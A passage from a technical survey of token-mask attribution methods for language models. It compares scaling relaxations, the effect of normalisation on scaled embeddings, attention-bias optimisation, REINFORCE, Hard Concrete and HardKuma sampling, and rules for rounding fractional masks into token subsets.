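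Another option is to do most of the computation in advance. *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning* (Barkan, Toib and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to produce the mask. Its training combines the two questions: the mask should hide as much as possible while preserving the prediction, and the opposite mask should change the prediction substantially.

### Penalty or budget

The penalty $\lambda$ sets the number of tokens only indirectly, so the analyst has to try several values, and the right one may differ between prompts.

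Researchers working on images had the same difficulty. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) dropped the penalty and fixed the area that the mask may cover. It then looked for the smallest area at which the model's output reached a chosen level. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, this avoids the sensitivity to $\lambda$.

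For tokens, the equivalent is to project the mask onto the budget after every gradient step. Projection replaces a mask that exceeds the budget with the closest one that meets it. If the step produced the values $v_i$ and their sum is too large after clipping, the projected entries are

$$m_i=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\,v_i-\tau)\bigr),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the entries add up to $k$. For example, the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2) and a budget of 1 give $\tau=0.4$ and the mask (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The entries now sum to 1, but three tokens still contribute. Projection limits the sum of the entries, which equals the number of kept tokens only when every entry is 0 or 1.

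*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) filters malicious instructions out of retrieved text. It uses projected gradient steps to give the text's spans weights that sum to 1, then keeps the $k$ spans with the highest weights. But its objective compares span embeddings with the query and never runs the language model.

### From images to text

The method comes from image classification. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) gave each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and used it to set how much to blur the pixel or blend it with an average colour or random noise. Their "deletion game" and "preservation game" are the remove question and the keep question for regions of an image. They optimized the mask with 300 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent.

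They also found that the optimiser can lower the score without hiding the object. In one case, the mask added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. In another, it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. To discourage such solutions, Fong and Vedaldi computed the mask at low resolution, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifted the mask slightly at random during optimisation.

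Requiring a smooth mask makes more sense for images than for text, because an object usually covers many adjacent pixels, while an important word can stand between two unimportant ones. For text, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) instead adds random noise to the masked representations and sets 5 percent of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random in each step. The optimised mask therefore has to work even when some tokens are fully present or absent.

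Text also has a more basic problem, which is that a scaled embedding is almost certainly an input the language model never received in ordinary training. The model has a fixed table with one embedding per token, and ordinary training only gives it rows of that table. An image classifier, by contrast, may have seen images similar to a half-blurred photograph in training.

The relaxed loss agrees with the original problem when every mask entry is 0 or 1. Between those values, it depends on how the network responds to vectors that did not appear in its training. Suppose the original output has a probability of 0.8 with a token and 0.2 without it. When that token's mask entry is 0.5, the probability could be 0.5, 0.8 or even 0.05, and the values at 0 and 1 don't determine which.

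The fractional masks include all the 0-or-1 masks, so the best fractional mask fits at least as well as the best 0-or-1 mask within the same budget. Gradient descent may not find the best one, and the fit of the mask it finds can come from partial tokens that rounding will either remove or fully restore.

### What normalisation does to a scaled embedding

In many current models there is a specific reason why partial tokens fit too well. These models normalise each token's vector before the first attention layer, which largely undoes the scaling. The usual method is RMSNorm:

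$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\lVert h\rVert^2+\epsilon}}\odot w$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector $h$, $\lVert h\rVert$ is its length, and $w$ is a list of learned weights that multiply the result entry by entry. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual values as $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$.

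RMSNorm is designed to be insensitive to the length of a vector. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which proposed it, hypothesises that this property explains why an earlier form of normalisation worked so well. *CWM* (2026), which adjusts the embeddings of keywords in a prompt, notes that RMSNorm cancels any scaling of an embedding in Qwen3-14b and Llama3.1-8b. The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon$ is zero. None of these papers applies the point to prompt masks, but the consequence takes only a few lines to derive.

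Let $r=\lVert e\rVert/\sqrt d$ be the typical size of one number in a token's embedding. With a zero baseline and a mask entry $a$, the normalised vector, before the weights $w$, is $ae/\sqrt{a^2r^2+\epsilon}$. The typical size of its entries is

$$s(a)=\frac{ar}{\sqrt{a^2r^2+\epsilon}}.$$

If $\epsilon$ were zero, $s(a)$ would equal 1 for every positive $a$, so $s(a)$ is the share of the normalised signal that passes. The table gives $s(a)$ for $r=0.02$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The slope is the rate at which this share changes with the mask entry.

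| Mask entry $a$ | Share that passes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.970 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.196 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

The share drops to one half only when the mask entry is about 0.03. Nearly all of the change in what the first attention layer receives happens when the entry is just above zero.

These values are realistic. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the embeddings of four open models to estimate how often rare characters appeared in each model's training data. Dividing each model's median embedding length by $\sqrt d$ gives $r$. The paper does not report $\epsilon$, so the last two columns cover both usual values and assume that the model applies RMSNorm directly to the embedding.

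| Model | Median length | $d$ | $r$ | Share at $a=0.2$, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | Share at $a=0.2$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.93 | 5,120 | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 4,096 | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0.81 | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 1.60 | 6,144 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The larger constant weakens the effect considerably, but a token with a mask entry of 0.2 still passes more than three times that share.

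The calculation covers only the input to the first attention layer. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes out the structure that most of these models share:

$$x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}+F_\ell\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\bigr)$$

Each layer $F_\ell$ works on the normalised vector and adds its result to the unnormalised one. A token with a mask entry of 0.2 therefore reaches the other positions through the first attention layer at almost full strength, but at its own position it continues to later layers at 20 percent of its original size. Those layers can respond to the mask entry, to a degree that depends on the model. The derivation also doesn't apply directly to models such as GPT-2 and BERT, which add a position vector to each embedding before normalising. In these models, shrinking the embedding makes the position vector dominate the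 sum.

### How the budget spreads over many tokens

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and the budget is 2. Setting every mask entry to 0.2 satisfies the budget, since the entries add up to 2. With $r=0.02$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the first attention layer still receives 97 percent of the normalised signal from every token. If the later layers respond weakly to the scaling, the output barely changes, and the optimisation result suggests that a budget of two tokens is enough to preserve it. Rounding with a threshold of 0.5 then removes all ten tokens. Choosing the two highest entries doesn't identify which tokens matter either, because all ten entries are equal.

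Spreading the budget over many tokens passes more signal because the curve is steep near 0 and flat above it. With a budget of 2, keeping two tokens in full passes two tokens' worth of signal, while keeping ten tokens at 0.2 passes 9.7. With 200 tokens and a budget of 5, an even spread gives each token an entry of 0.025 and passes 45 percent of its signal. The total is about 89 tokens' worth, compared with at most 5 for any 0-or-1 mask within the budget.

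A penalty on the sum causes similar trouble, as a simplified model shows. Suppose each token raises the log-probability of the output by $g_i\,s(m_i)$, where $g_i$ is the token's importance, and ignore interactions and the effect of scaling on later layers. The entry settles where a small increase would bring as much benefit as it costs, which is where $g_i$ times the slope equals $\lambda$. With the same $r$ and $\epsilon$, this has two consequences:

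- A 0-or-1 choice would keep any token whose importance is greater than about $\lambda$. The relaxation followed by a threshold of 0.5 keeps only tokens whose importance is greater than about $51\lambda$.
- Except near 0, the slope is about $\epsilon/(r^2a^3)$, so the entry grows with the cube root of importance. A token with importance $8\lambda$ gets an entry of 0.27, and one with importance $64\lambda$ gets 0.54.

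The entries for tokens in this range are in the correct order, but the threshold is far too strict. In real prompts, tokens interact and later layers respond to the scaling, so the factor of 51 does not apply.

The remove question differs because spreading the budget gains little. Spreading a removal budget of 2 over ten tokens sets each mask entry to 0.8, at which more than 99 percent of the signal still passes. An entry has to come close to 0 to have any effect on the first attention layer. The more likely problem is that the optimiser gets almost no guidance about which tokens to remove.

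### The gradient at the full prompt

That lack of guidance is worst when the optimisation starts from the full prompt, with every mask entry at 1. Fong and Vedaldi point out that when a mask multiplies the input, the gradient at this point equals the ordinary gradient times the input. For a token, this is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient. After the first normalisation, with $r=0.02$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the slope of the token's share at this point is 0.0025. Removing the token lowers its share from 1 to 0, so the gradient understates the change by a factor of about 400.

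Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved a closely related result for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. They showed that normalisation multiplies the total of gradient times input by

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}.$$

For RMSNorm, $r^2$ replaces the variance, and the factor is again 0.0025. The gradient with respect to the whole embedding need not be small, because normalisation suppresses only changes in length. A mask with a zero baseline changes only the embedding's length.

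Some gradient still arrives through the path that bypasses normalisation, so a scaling relaxation can move away from the full prompt. But this gradient carries little information about how the token affects other positions through the first attention layer. If the gradient is small overall, the penalty dominates and lowers all the mask entries at a similar rate until they reach the steep part of the curve.

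Ali and colleagues avoid the collapse by treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant during the backward pass. This restores the missing gradient without changing the model's output for any mask. It could improve the direction of the first steps, but a mask with ten tokens at 0.2 would fit as well as before. The search could also start from a different mask. Fong and Vedaldi began with one that already suppressed the classifier's score by 99 percent.

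In some architectures, the gradient instead becomes very large near 0. Liu and colleagues shrank the embedding of one token in the middle of a text and measured the gradient with respect to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient stayed between 56 and 98, because attention to earlier tokens restored a normal scale within one layer. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which replaces many attention layers with gated recurrent ones, the gradient grew roughly in inverse proportion to the embedding's length and exceeded $10^{34}$. Liu and colleagues studied embeddings that become this small by accident during training, but a scaling relaxation produces them whenever it removes a token, so its gradients could become unusable on models of this type.

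### Blending towards a mask token

A baseline of ordinary length prevents most of this. As the mask entry $a$ falls, the blended embedding turns towards the baseline, and normalisation preserves that change in direction. If the two embeddings are equally long and perpendicular, the token's share of the normalised vector is $a/\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}$, ignoring $\epsilon$. This share is 0.71 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.24 when $a$ is 0.2, so ten tokens at 0.2 would each pass 24 percent of their signal instead of 97 percent. The gradient at the full prompt also recovers, because a small step away from $a=1$ adds a component in the baseline's direction.

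*What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses BERT's mask token in this way in a classifier that selects its own rationales. The mask token appeared throughout BERT's original training, so an embedding fully replaced by it is a familiar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument for a model trained with such a token, and adds that ordinary text generators never learned to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information. The argument applies only to full replacement, not to intermediate blends of the original and mask embeddings.

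An unused row of the embedding table is a poor substitute baseline. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that the rows Qwen3.8-27B never uses have a median length of 0.23, about a quarter of an ordinary token's length. If we again assume the baseline is perpendicular to the token's embedding, a token with a mask entry of 0.2 still passes 71 percent of its signal. In MiniCPM5-2B, the unused rows are exactly zero, so blending a token towards one of them is the same as multiplying its embedding by the mask entry.

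### Optimising an attention bias for each token

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, leave the embeddings alone and adjust attention. In an attention layer, position $i$ gives each token $j$ a score $L_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds a number $\alpha_j$ to the scores of token $j$:

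$$\text{weight}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(L_{ij}+\alpha_j)}{\sum_l\exp(L_{il}+\alpha_l)}$$

A bias of 0 changes nothing, and an increasingly negative bias approaches the blocked-attention removal rule. A positive bias gives the token more attention than it had originally, which no mask between 0 and 1 can do. Each token has a single bias for all heads and layers, because separate ones made the optimisation unstable without improving the results. The loss is

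$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x,\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each bias to a number between 0 and 1. The optimisation takes 50 to 200 steps of Adam.

RMSNorm cannot cancel the bias, which enters after normalisation and acts in every layer. But adding the same number to all the scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If the output is a single token, lowering the bias of every prompt token from 0 to −2 has no effect on the model, yet for ten prompt tokens it reduces the sum in the penalty from 5 to 1.2. The sum therefore does not measure how many tokens the model is using, and only the differences between biases are informative.

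Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ABO by hiding a sentence containing a password in unrelated text and asking the model for the password. They measured how much of the total attribution score went to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. For LLaMA-2-7B, ABO's figure was 41.75 percent with 1,000 tokens of context and 18.83 percent with 4,000, compared with 21.15 and 6.62 percent for the best of the existing methods. At both lengths, ABO still gave most of the score to irrelevant text.

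In a second experiment, which comes closer to choosing a subset, Qwen3-14B answered questions about long documents after their lowest-scoring tokens were removed. The table compares ABO with AT2, a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head and was the strongest alternative on this model.

| Tokens removed | Accuracy with AT2 | Accuracy with ABO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.1 | 82.3 |
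| 50% | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 97% | 9.5 | 15.6 |

ABO has an advantage only when few tokens remain, which is the case that matters for a short explanation. But its accuracy also falls steeply there, from 65.1 percent with a tenth of the tokens to 15.6 percent with 3 percent of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy with the optimised biases in place of the pruned text, so their results cannot separate the rounding loss from the difficulty of answering with so little context. They acknowledge that the results vary between runs, which they attribute to an irregular loss surface.

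## Relaxing the mask by making it random

A mask entry of 0.3 can also mean a 30 percent chance of keeping the token. A random-mask relaxation draws each entry as 0 or 1, runs the model on the resulting prompt, and adjusts the probabilities to improve the average fit over many draws. In its pure form, this method never gives the model a partly kept token.

### The average fit

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of keeping token $i$, with independent draws for different tokens. If $f(m)$ is the fit of mask $m$, minus any penalty on its size, the objective is

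$$F(\pi)=\sum_{m\in\{0,1\}^n} f(m)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i^{m_i}(1-\pi_i)^{1-m_i}.$$

This is a sum over all $2^n$ masks, each weighted by its probability. For any one token, it splits into two parts:

$$F(\pi)=\pi_i\,F(\pi\mid m_i=1)+(1-\pi_i)\,F(\pi\mid m_i=0)$$

Neither average on the right depends on $\pi_i$, so with the other probabilities fixed, $F$ is linear in $\pi_i$ and reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. Starting from any probabilities, we can set the first token's to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the higher average, then do the same for the second, and so on. No step lowers the average, and after $n$ steps every entry is 0 or 1. Some 0-or-1 mask therefore does at least as well as any fractional setting.

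Vafa and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the choices for different tokens may depend on each other. A selector assigns a probability to every subset $S$, and the objective is the average of $\log p(y\mid x_S)-\lambda|S|$ under those probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest of its values, so no selector beats one that always picks the best subset. (If several subsets tie for best, a mixture of them does equally well.) They use this result to argue for searching over subsets directly.

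The scaling relaxation has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, ten tokens with mask entries of 0.2 passed 97 percent of their signal to the first attention layer, which no mask with two tokens could match. If the 0.2 entries are keep probabilities instead, a typical draw removes most of the ten tokens completely. If the output needs two particular tokens, only 4 percent of draws contain both, so the average fit is poor.

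The guarantee depends on being able to change each probability separately. Under a budget on their sum, raising one probability can require lowering another, and a fractional setting can then have a higher average than any 0-or-1 mask within the budget.

### Why the search is still hard

Without a budget, the highest average fit equals the fit of the best 0-or-1 mask. Solving the relaxation is therefore no easier in general than solving the original problem, which is NP-hard.

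In practice, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and the average fit can have a great many of them. A mask is a local maximum of $F$ if adding or removing any one token makes the fit worse, because a small move towards any other mask then lowers the average. The search also has to estimate the average from a sample, because there are too many masks, $2^{200}$, to compute it exactly. If the fit varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 forward passes has a standard error of 0.02.

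The story prompt shows how local maxima arise. Let $d$, $p$, $h$ and $s$ be the probabilities of removing "doctor", "patient", "his" and "story". With the invented numbers used before, the average drop in the output's probability is

$$0.02d+0.03p+0.10h+0.20s+0.55dp.$$

The interaction counts only when a draw removes both "doctor" and "patient", which happens with probability $dp$. The formula includes no interactions among larger sets of words. It can't be exactly right, because it gives a drop of 0.90 from a probability of 0.80 when all four words are removed. Correcting this one case would change the figures below only slightly.

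The gradient for each word is the rate at which the average drop grows with that word's removal probability:

| Removal probability of every word | doctor | patient | his | story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the full prompt) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

At the full prompt, the gradient consists of the separate scores, so it ranks "story" and "his" first. But it measures the effects of real removals, whereas the gradient of a scaling relaxation at the same point can understate those effects by a factor of several hundred at the first attention layer.

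With a budget of two words, removing "story" and "his" is a local maximum with a drop of 0.30. Moving a little probability to "doctor" and "patient" lowers the average drop, because their interaction contributes very little while both probabilities are small. If the search takes equal amounts from "story" and "his" and divides them evenly between "doctor" and "patient", the average exceeds 0.30 only after it has taken more than 0.45 from each. The smallest shift that raises the average above 0.30 takes about 0.55, all from "his".

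Whether a search gets stuck there depends on its starting point and step size. Suppose it starts from the full prompt and projects its probabilities onto the budget after every step. With a step size of 1, it reaches "doctor" and "patient", because their probabilities rise together and strengthen each other's gradients before "story" and "his" can use up the budget. With a step size of 10, the first step gives most of the budget to "story" and "his", and after three steps the search is stuck with that pair.

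Starting each of the four words at 0.5 also meets the budget, and from there the gradient immediately points toward the right pair. A draw that removes "doctor" has an even chance of removing "patient" too, so the average reflects their interaction.

This remedy does not work for long prompts. Spreading a budget of five evenly over 200 tokens gives each a removal probability of 0.025, which still leaves "doctor" and "patient" far behind the other two words. "Doctor" overtakes "his" only when the probability of removing "patient" exceeds 0.145. Starting every token at 0.5 would exceed the budget and remove about 100 tokens per draw. With that many tokens missing, the original output may be so unlikely that no single token makes a visible difference.

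### Score-function gradients

One way to estimate the gradient uses only complete 0-or-1 masks. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If $q_\theta(m)$ is the probability of drawing mask $m$ under the adjustable parameters $\theta$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(m)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(m)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(m)\bigr].$$

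The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a sample of masks gives an estimate of it. For the remove question, with a separate removal probability $r_i$ for each token, the steps are:

1. Draw a mask, removing each token with its current probability.
2. Run the model once and record the drop in the output's probability.
3. For each token, multiply the drop by $1/r_i$ if the draw removed the token and by $-1/(1-r_i)$ if the draw kept it.
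4. Average the results over several masks and move the probabilities in that direction.

This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE or policy gradient. It is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average. It also needs no backward pass through the model, so an analyst can use it with access to output probabilities but not weights.

The estimates are noisy because each token's estimate is computed from the fit of the whole mask. Suppose all four removal probabilities are 0.5 and a draw removes "doctor" and "story", which lowers the output's probability by 0.22. Both words get an estimate of +0.44, and "patient" and "his" get −0.44, although "story" caused nearly all the drop. The correct gradient for "doctor" is 0.295, but a single draw's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.08, almost as large as the difference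 between the gradients for "doctor" and "story". At 100 draws a step, 300 steps take 30,000 forward passes, or ten minutes at the speed assumed earlier.

To reduce the noise, the analyst subtracts a baseline, a typical drop, from every recorded drop before multiplying. This leaves the average estimate unchanged because the multipliers average zero. In the example, subtracting the mean drop of 0.31 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.8 to just under 0.5. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) describes baselines as the most important and widely used way of reducing the variance.

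No baseline helps if the draws never contain the relevant combination. If "doctor" and "patient" each have a removal probability of 0.025, the chance of removing both is 0.000625 per draw, so 100 draws have only about a 6 percent chance of including such a case. Without one, the sample contains no evidence of the interaction.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used this estimator to train a word selector. One network reads a beer review and gives each word a probability of selection, and a second predicts the rating from the selected words alone. They trained both together on many reviews, so a new review needs no separate optimisation. When explaining the rating for appearance, the selector chose 13 percent of the words, and 94.8 percent of those were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance. A version in which each choice depended on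 the earlier ones selected 14 percent of the words, and 96.3 percent of those were in the marked sentences.

These percentages measure agreement with people's markings, not how close the selector came to the best subset for the second network. That network also learned to work with the selector and is not an existing model that someone wanted to explain.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that REINFORCE has high variance and is particularly sensitive to training settings. They attributed the variance to the number of possible rationales, which is too large to explore efficiently.

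### Smooth random samples

In a scaling relaxation, the fit changes smoothly with the mask, so a backward pass can compute how to adjust each token's scale. This doesn't work when each mask entry is drawn as 0 or 1, because a small change in a token's probability usually leaves the draw unchanged and occasionally flips it.

Maddison and colleagues therefore replace the draw with a smooth function of random noise, which they call a Concrete variable. Other researchers call the same construction Gumbel-softmax. For a yes-or-no choice, one draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

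$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the odds of keeping the token, so $\alpha=1$ means the token is kept with probability 0.5. The temperature $\beta$ controls how close the samples lie to 0 and 1. Rounding $s$ at 0.5 reproduces the original random choice exactly. Without rounding, the gradient can flow from the loss through the model to $\alpha$.

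Such gradients vary much less than score-function estimates, but they are biased because they are gradients of an average over fractional masks rather than of $F$. The argument that some 0-or-1 mask attains the best value no longer applies, and the model again processes partial tokens.

With normalisation, the bias can be large. If the sample $s$ multiplies the token's embedding, and $r=0.02$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ as is typical (see the last section), the first attention layer loses at least half of the token's normalised signal only when $s$ falls below about 0.03. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, half of the samples should act as removals, but only 15 percent are that small. The other 85 percent keep more than half of the signal.

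A lower temperature helps. At $\beta=0.1$, 41 percent of the samples fall below 0.03. But the sigmoid is then so steep that most samples have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one, which makes the gradient estimate noisy again.

### Samples that can be exactly 0 or 1

Louizos and colleagues needed exact zeros for a different purpose, which was to remove weights from a neural network during training. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, stretch the Concrete sample beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clip it:

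$$\bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s))$$

In their example, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. The clipped value $z$ follows what they call the Hard Concrete distribution. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, four draws of $u$ give:

| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value $\bar s$ | Mask entry $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.059 | −0.029 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
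| 0.9 | 0.988 | 1.085 | 1 |

At these settings, 23 percent of the samples are exactly 0, 23 percent are exactly 1, and the other 54 percent are fractional. By the same normalisation calculation, a token with a keep probability of 0.5 passes more than half of its signal in 74 percent of the samples. That is lower than the 85 percent for plain Concrete samples, but still well above the 50 percent that real removal would give.

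Clipping also stops the gradient. If $\bar s$ is −0.029, a slightly larger $\alpha$ still gives a mask entry of 0, so that draw provides no information about how the token affects the fit. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients become sparse, but don't expect this to be a problem, since networks with ReLU units train well with the same property. For a prompt mask, however, all the gradient information about a token's effect on the fit comes from draws in which that token is partly present. The exact zeros and ones do improve the context in which the other tokens are tested.

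The size penalty is easier to handle, because the probability of a non-zero entry has a formula:

$$P(z\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Adding these probabilities over all tokens gives the expected number of tokens that are at least partly present, without sampling. The penalty therefore counts every fractional token as a whole one. For $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the probability that a token is at least partly present is 0.77.

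Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, apply the same stretching and clipping to text. They replace the Concrete distribution with the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The steps of their HardKuma sample are

$$k=\bigl(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\bigr)^{1/a},\qquad t=l+(r-l)k,\qquad h=\min(1,\max(0,t)),$$

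where $l$ and $r$ are now the ends of the stretched range. With $a=b=0.5$, $l=-0.1$, $r=1.1$ and $u=0.1$, the value of $k$ is 0.036, the stretched value is −0.057, and the mask entry is 0. The probabilities of exactly 0 and exactly 1 again have formulas, and here they are 0.16 and 0.21. Bastings and colleagues use the formula for 0 to adjust the penalty automatically during training until the expected share of selected words reaches a target.

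On the beer reviews, they compared HardKuma with their own reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' method. The table shows the percentage of selected words that lay in the marked sentences when both methods selected the same share of the text.

| Aspect of the beer | Text selected | Score-function training | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5 | 89.8 |

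*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* compares the two more directly as optimisers, but on neurons instead of tokens. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched a language model's 1,300 hidden units for a small group whose replacement would change a verb from singular to plural or back. At the same sparsity setting, Hard Concrete changed the verb in 92.3 percent of cases, using an average of 4.3 units, and took half an hour. The score-function method, with a baseline to reduce variance, reached 87.6 percent with 6.0 units in 3.6 hours. A looser sparsity setting raised the score-function method's success rate to 100 percent, but with 20 units.

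In this experiment, smooth samples gave a smaller and more effective set in about a seventh of the time. But the optimiser could also learn each neuron's replacement value, whereas the removal rule for a prompt is normally fixed in advance. The model was also an LSTM, an older kind of network without the attention layers and normalisation discussed above. Jain and colleagues raise a concern specific to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They say masks that tend to zero out embeddings may hurt training, especially when the model's lower layers are frozen, as all layers are in prompt attribution.

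### From random masks to a fixed one

An explanation has to be a single mask, so the randomness must go at the end. For this, Louizos and colleagues replace the random sample with a fixed value:

$$\hat z=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\ \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\bigr)$$

With the same constants, the fixed value is exactly 0 only if $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4, and exactly 1 only if it is above 2.4. At $\log\alpha=-1$ and a temperature of 0.5, the entry was exactly 0 in 45 percent of the training samples, but the fixed value is 0.22. Multiplying a network weight by 0.22 is harmless because it just gives a smaller weight. But if a token's embedding is multiplied by 0.22, the first attention layer still receives 98 percent of the normalised signal.

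For each mask entry, Bastings and colleagues choose the most likely of three outcomes: exactly 0, exactly 1, or something in between. In the third case, they use the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution. With $a=b=0.5$, the third outcome has a probability of 0.64, so the entry would be about 0.53. Their classifier was trained with such values, but an ordinary language model was not.

A threshold of 0.5 removes the fractions, but it can select a mask unlike any that produced the high average. Suppose that a prompt states a fact ten times, that one copy is enough, and that each copy has a keep probability of 0.3. At least one copy survives in 97 percent of the draws, so the average fit is excellent, but the threshold removes all ten. This can happen even when every draw is a true 0-or-1 mask. A penalty of 0.04 per copy would make the gradient zero at this point, but the point is not a maximum,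 because raising one probability while lowering another would improve the objective. With noisy gradients, the search should eventually drift away from this point, but it may not if it stops early.

Researchers who prune language models have described a similar problem. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn masks over attention heads and other components. They argue that training with random Hard Concrete masks and then using fixed ones creates a mismatch that can degrade the model, and that the sampling noise slows convergence. Their method avoids random sampling and gradually sharpens a smooth count of the active components. An extra penalty pushes each component's contribution to that count towards 0 or 1.

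*MaskLoRA* (Rafiuddin, 2026) uses its trained gates to mask tokens only during training. The method freezes a language model and adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights. It trains with Hard Concrete gates, at a temperature that falls from 2.0 to 0.1. After training, it instead scores each token by how much the adapter changes the model's internal representation of it, and keeps the tokens above a threshold or the $k$ with the highest scores.

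Rafiuddin supports this rule with a proof that the divergence between the full and masked predictions is at most a constant times the sum of the dropped tokens' scores. Keeping the highest-scoring tokens minimises this upper bound, but it need not minimise the divergence itself. Like any sum of separate scores, the bound can't represent the interaction between "doctor" and "patient". The training loss is also puzzling because, as printed, one of its terms adds each token's score times its gate. Minimising that term pushes down the gates of high-scoring tokens, which the method later keeps.

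The results are good when many tokens remain. The average score on five language-understanding tests fell from 88.4 with all tokens to 87.7 with half of them and 86.8 with 30 percent. But 30 percent of a 200-token prompt is still 60 tokens, so we can learn little from these scores about explanations of five tokens.

Training on true 0-or-1 masks avoids partial tokens but not the final threshold. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) trains on such masks with policy gradient to select whole sentences. The reward combines the keep and remove questions. It rises when the selected sentences alone preserve the model's prediction, and falls when the unselected ones also preserve it. A third term penalises selecting more or less text than a target share. After training, a sentence is included in the explanation if its score is at least 0.5.

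The selector also learned from explanations that people had marked. Adding the policy-gradient reward improved agreement with those markings by up to one point of F1 (a measure combining precision and recall, out of 100) on film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, but did not improve it on a fact-checking dataset. Other estimators, such as straight-through estimation and exact sampling of $k$-token subsets, put a 0-or-1 mask through the model and still use its gradients.

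## Turning a fractional mask back into tokens

Both kinds of relaxation usually end with fractional mask entries such as 0.52 and 0.48, and a rounding rule determines which of those tokens to keep. The table shows the approximate compute each common rule needs for a 200-token prompt, assuming that every entry is fractional and that estimating an average takes 100 forward passes.

| Rule | How to choose the tokens | Forward passes |
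|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keep every token with an entry of at least 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-k | Keep the $k$ tokens with the highest entries | 0 |
| Sampling | Draw many masks at random and keep the best one within the budget | 1 per mask tested |
| One at a time | Set each token in turn to 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher average fit | about 40,000 |
| Exchange | Move probability between two tokens until one reaches 0 or 1, in the direction that gives the higher average fit | about 40,000 |

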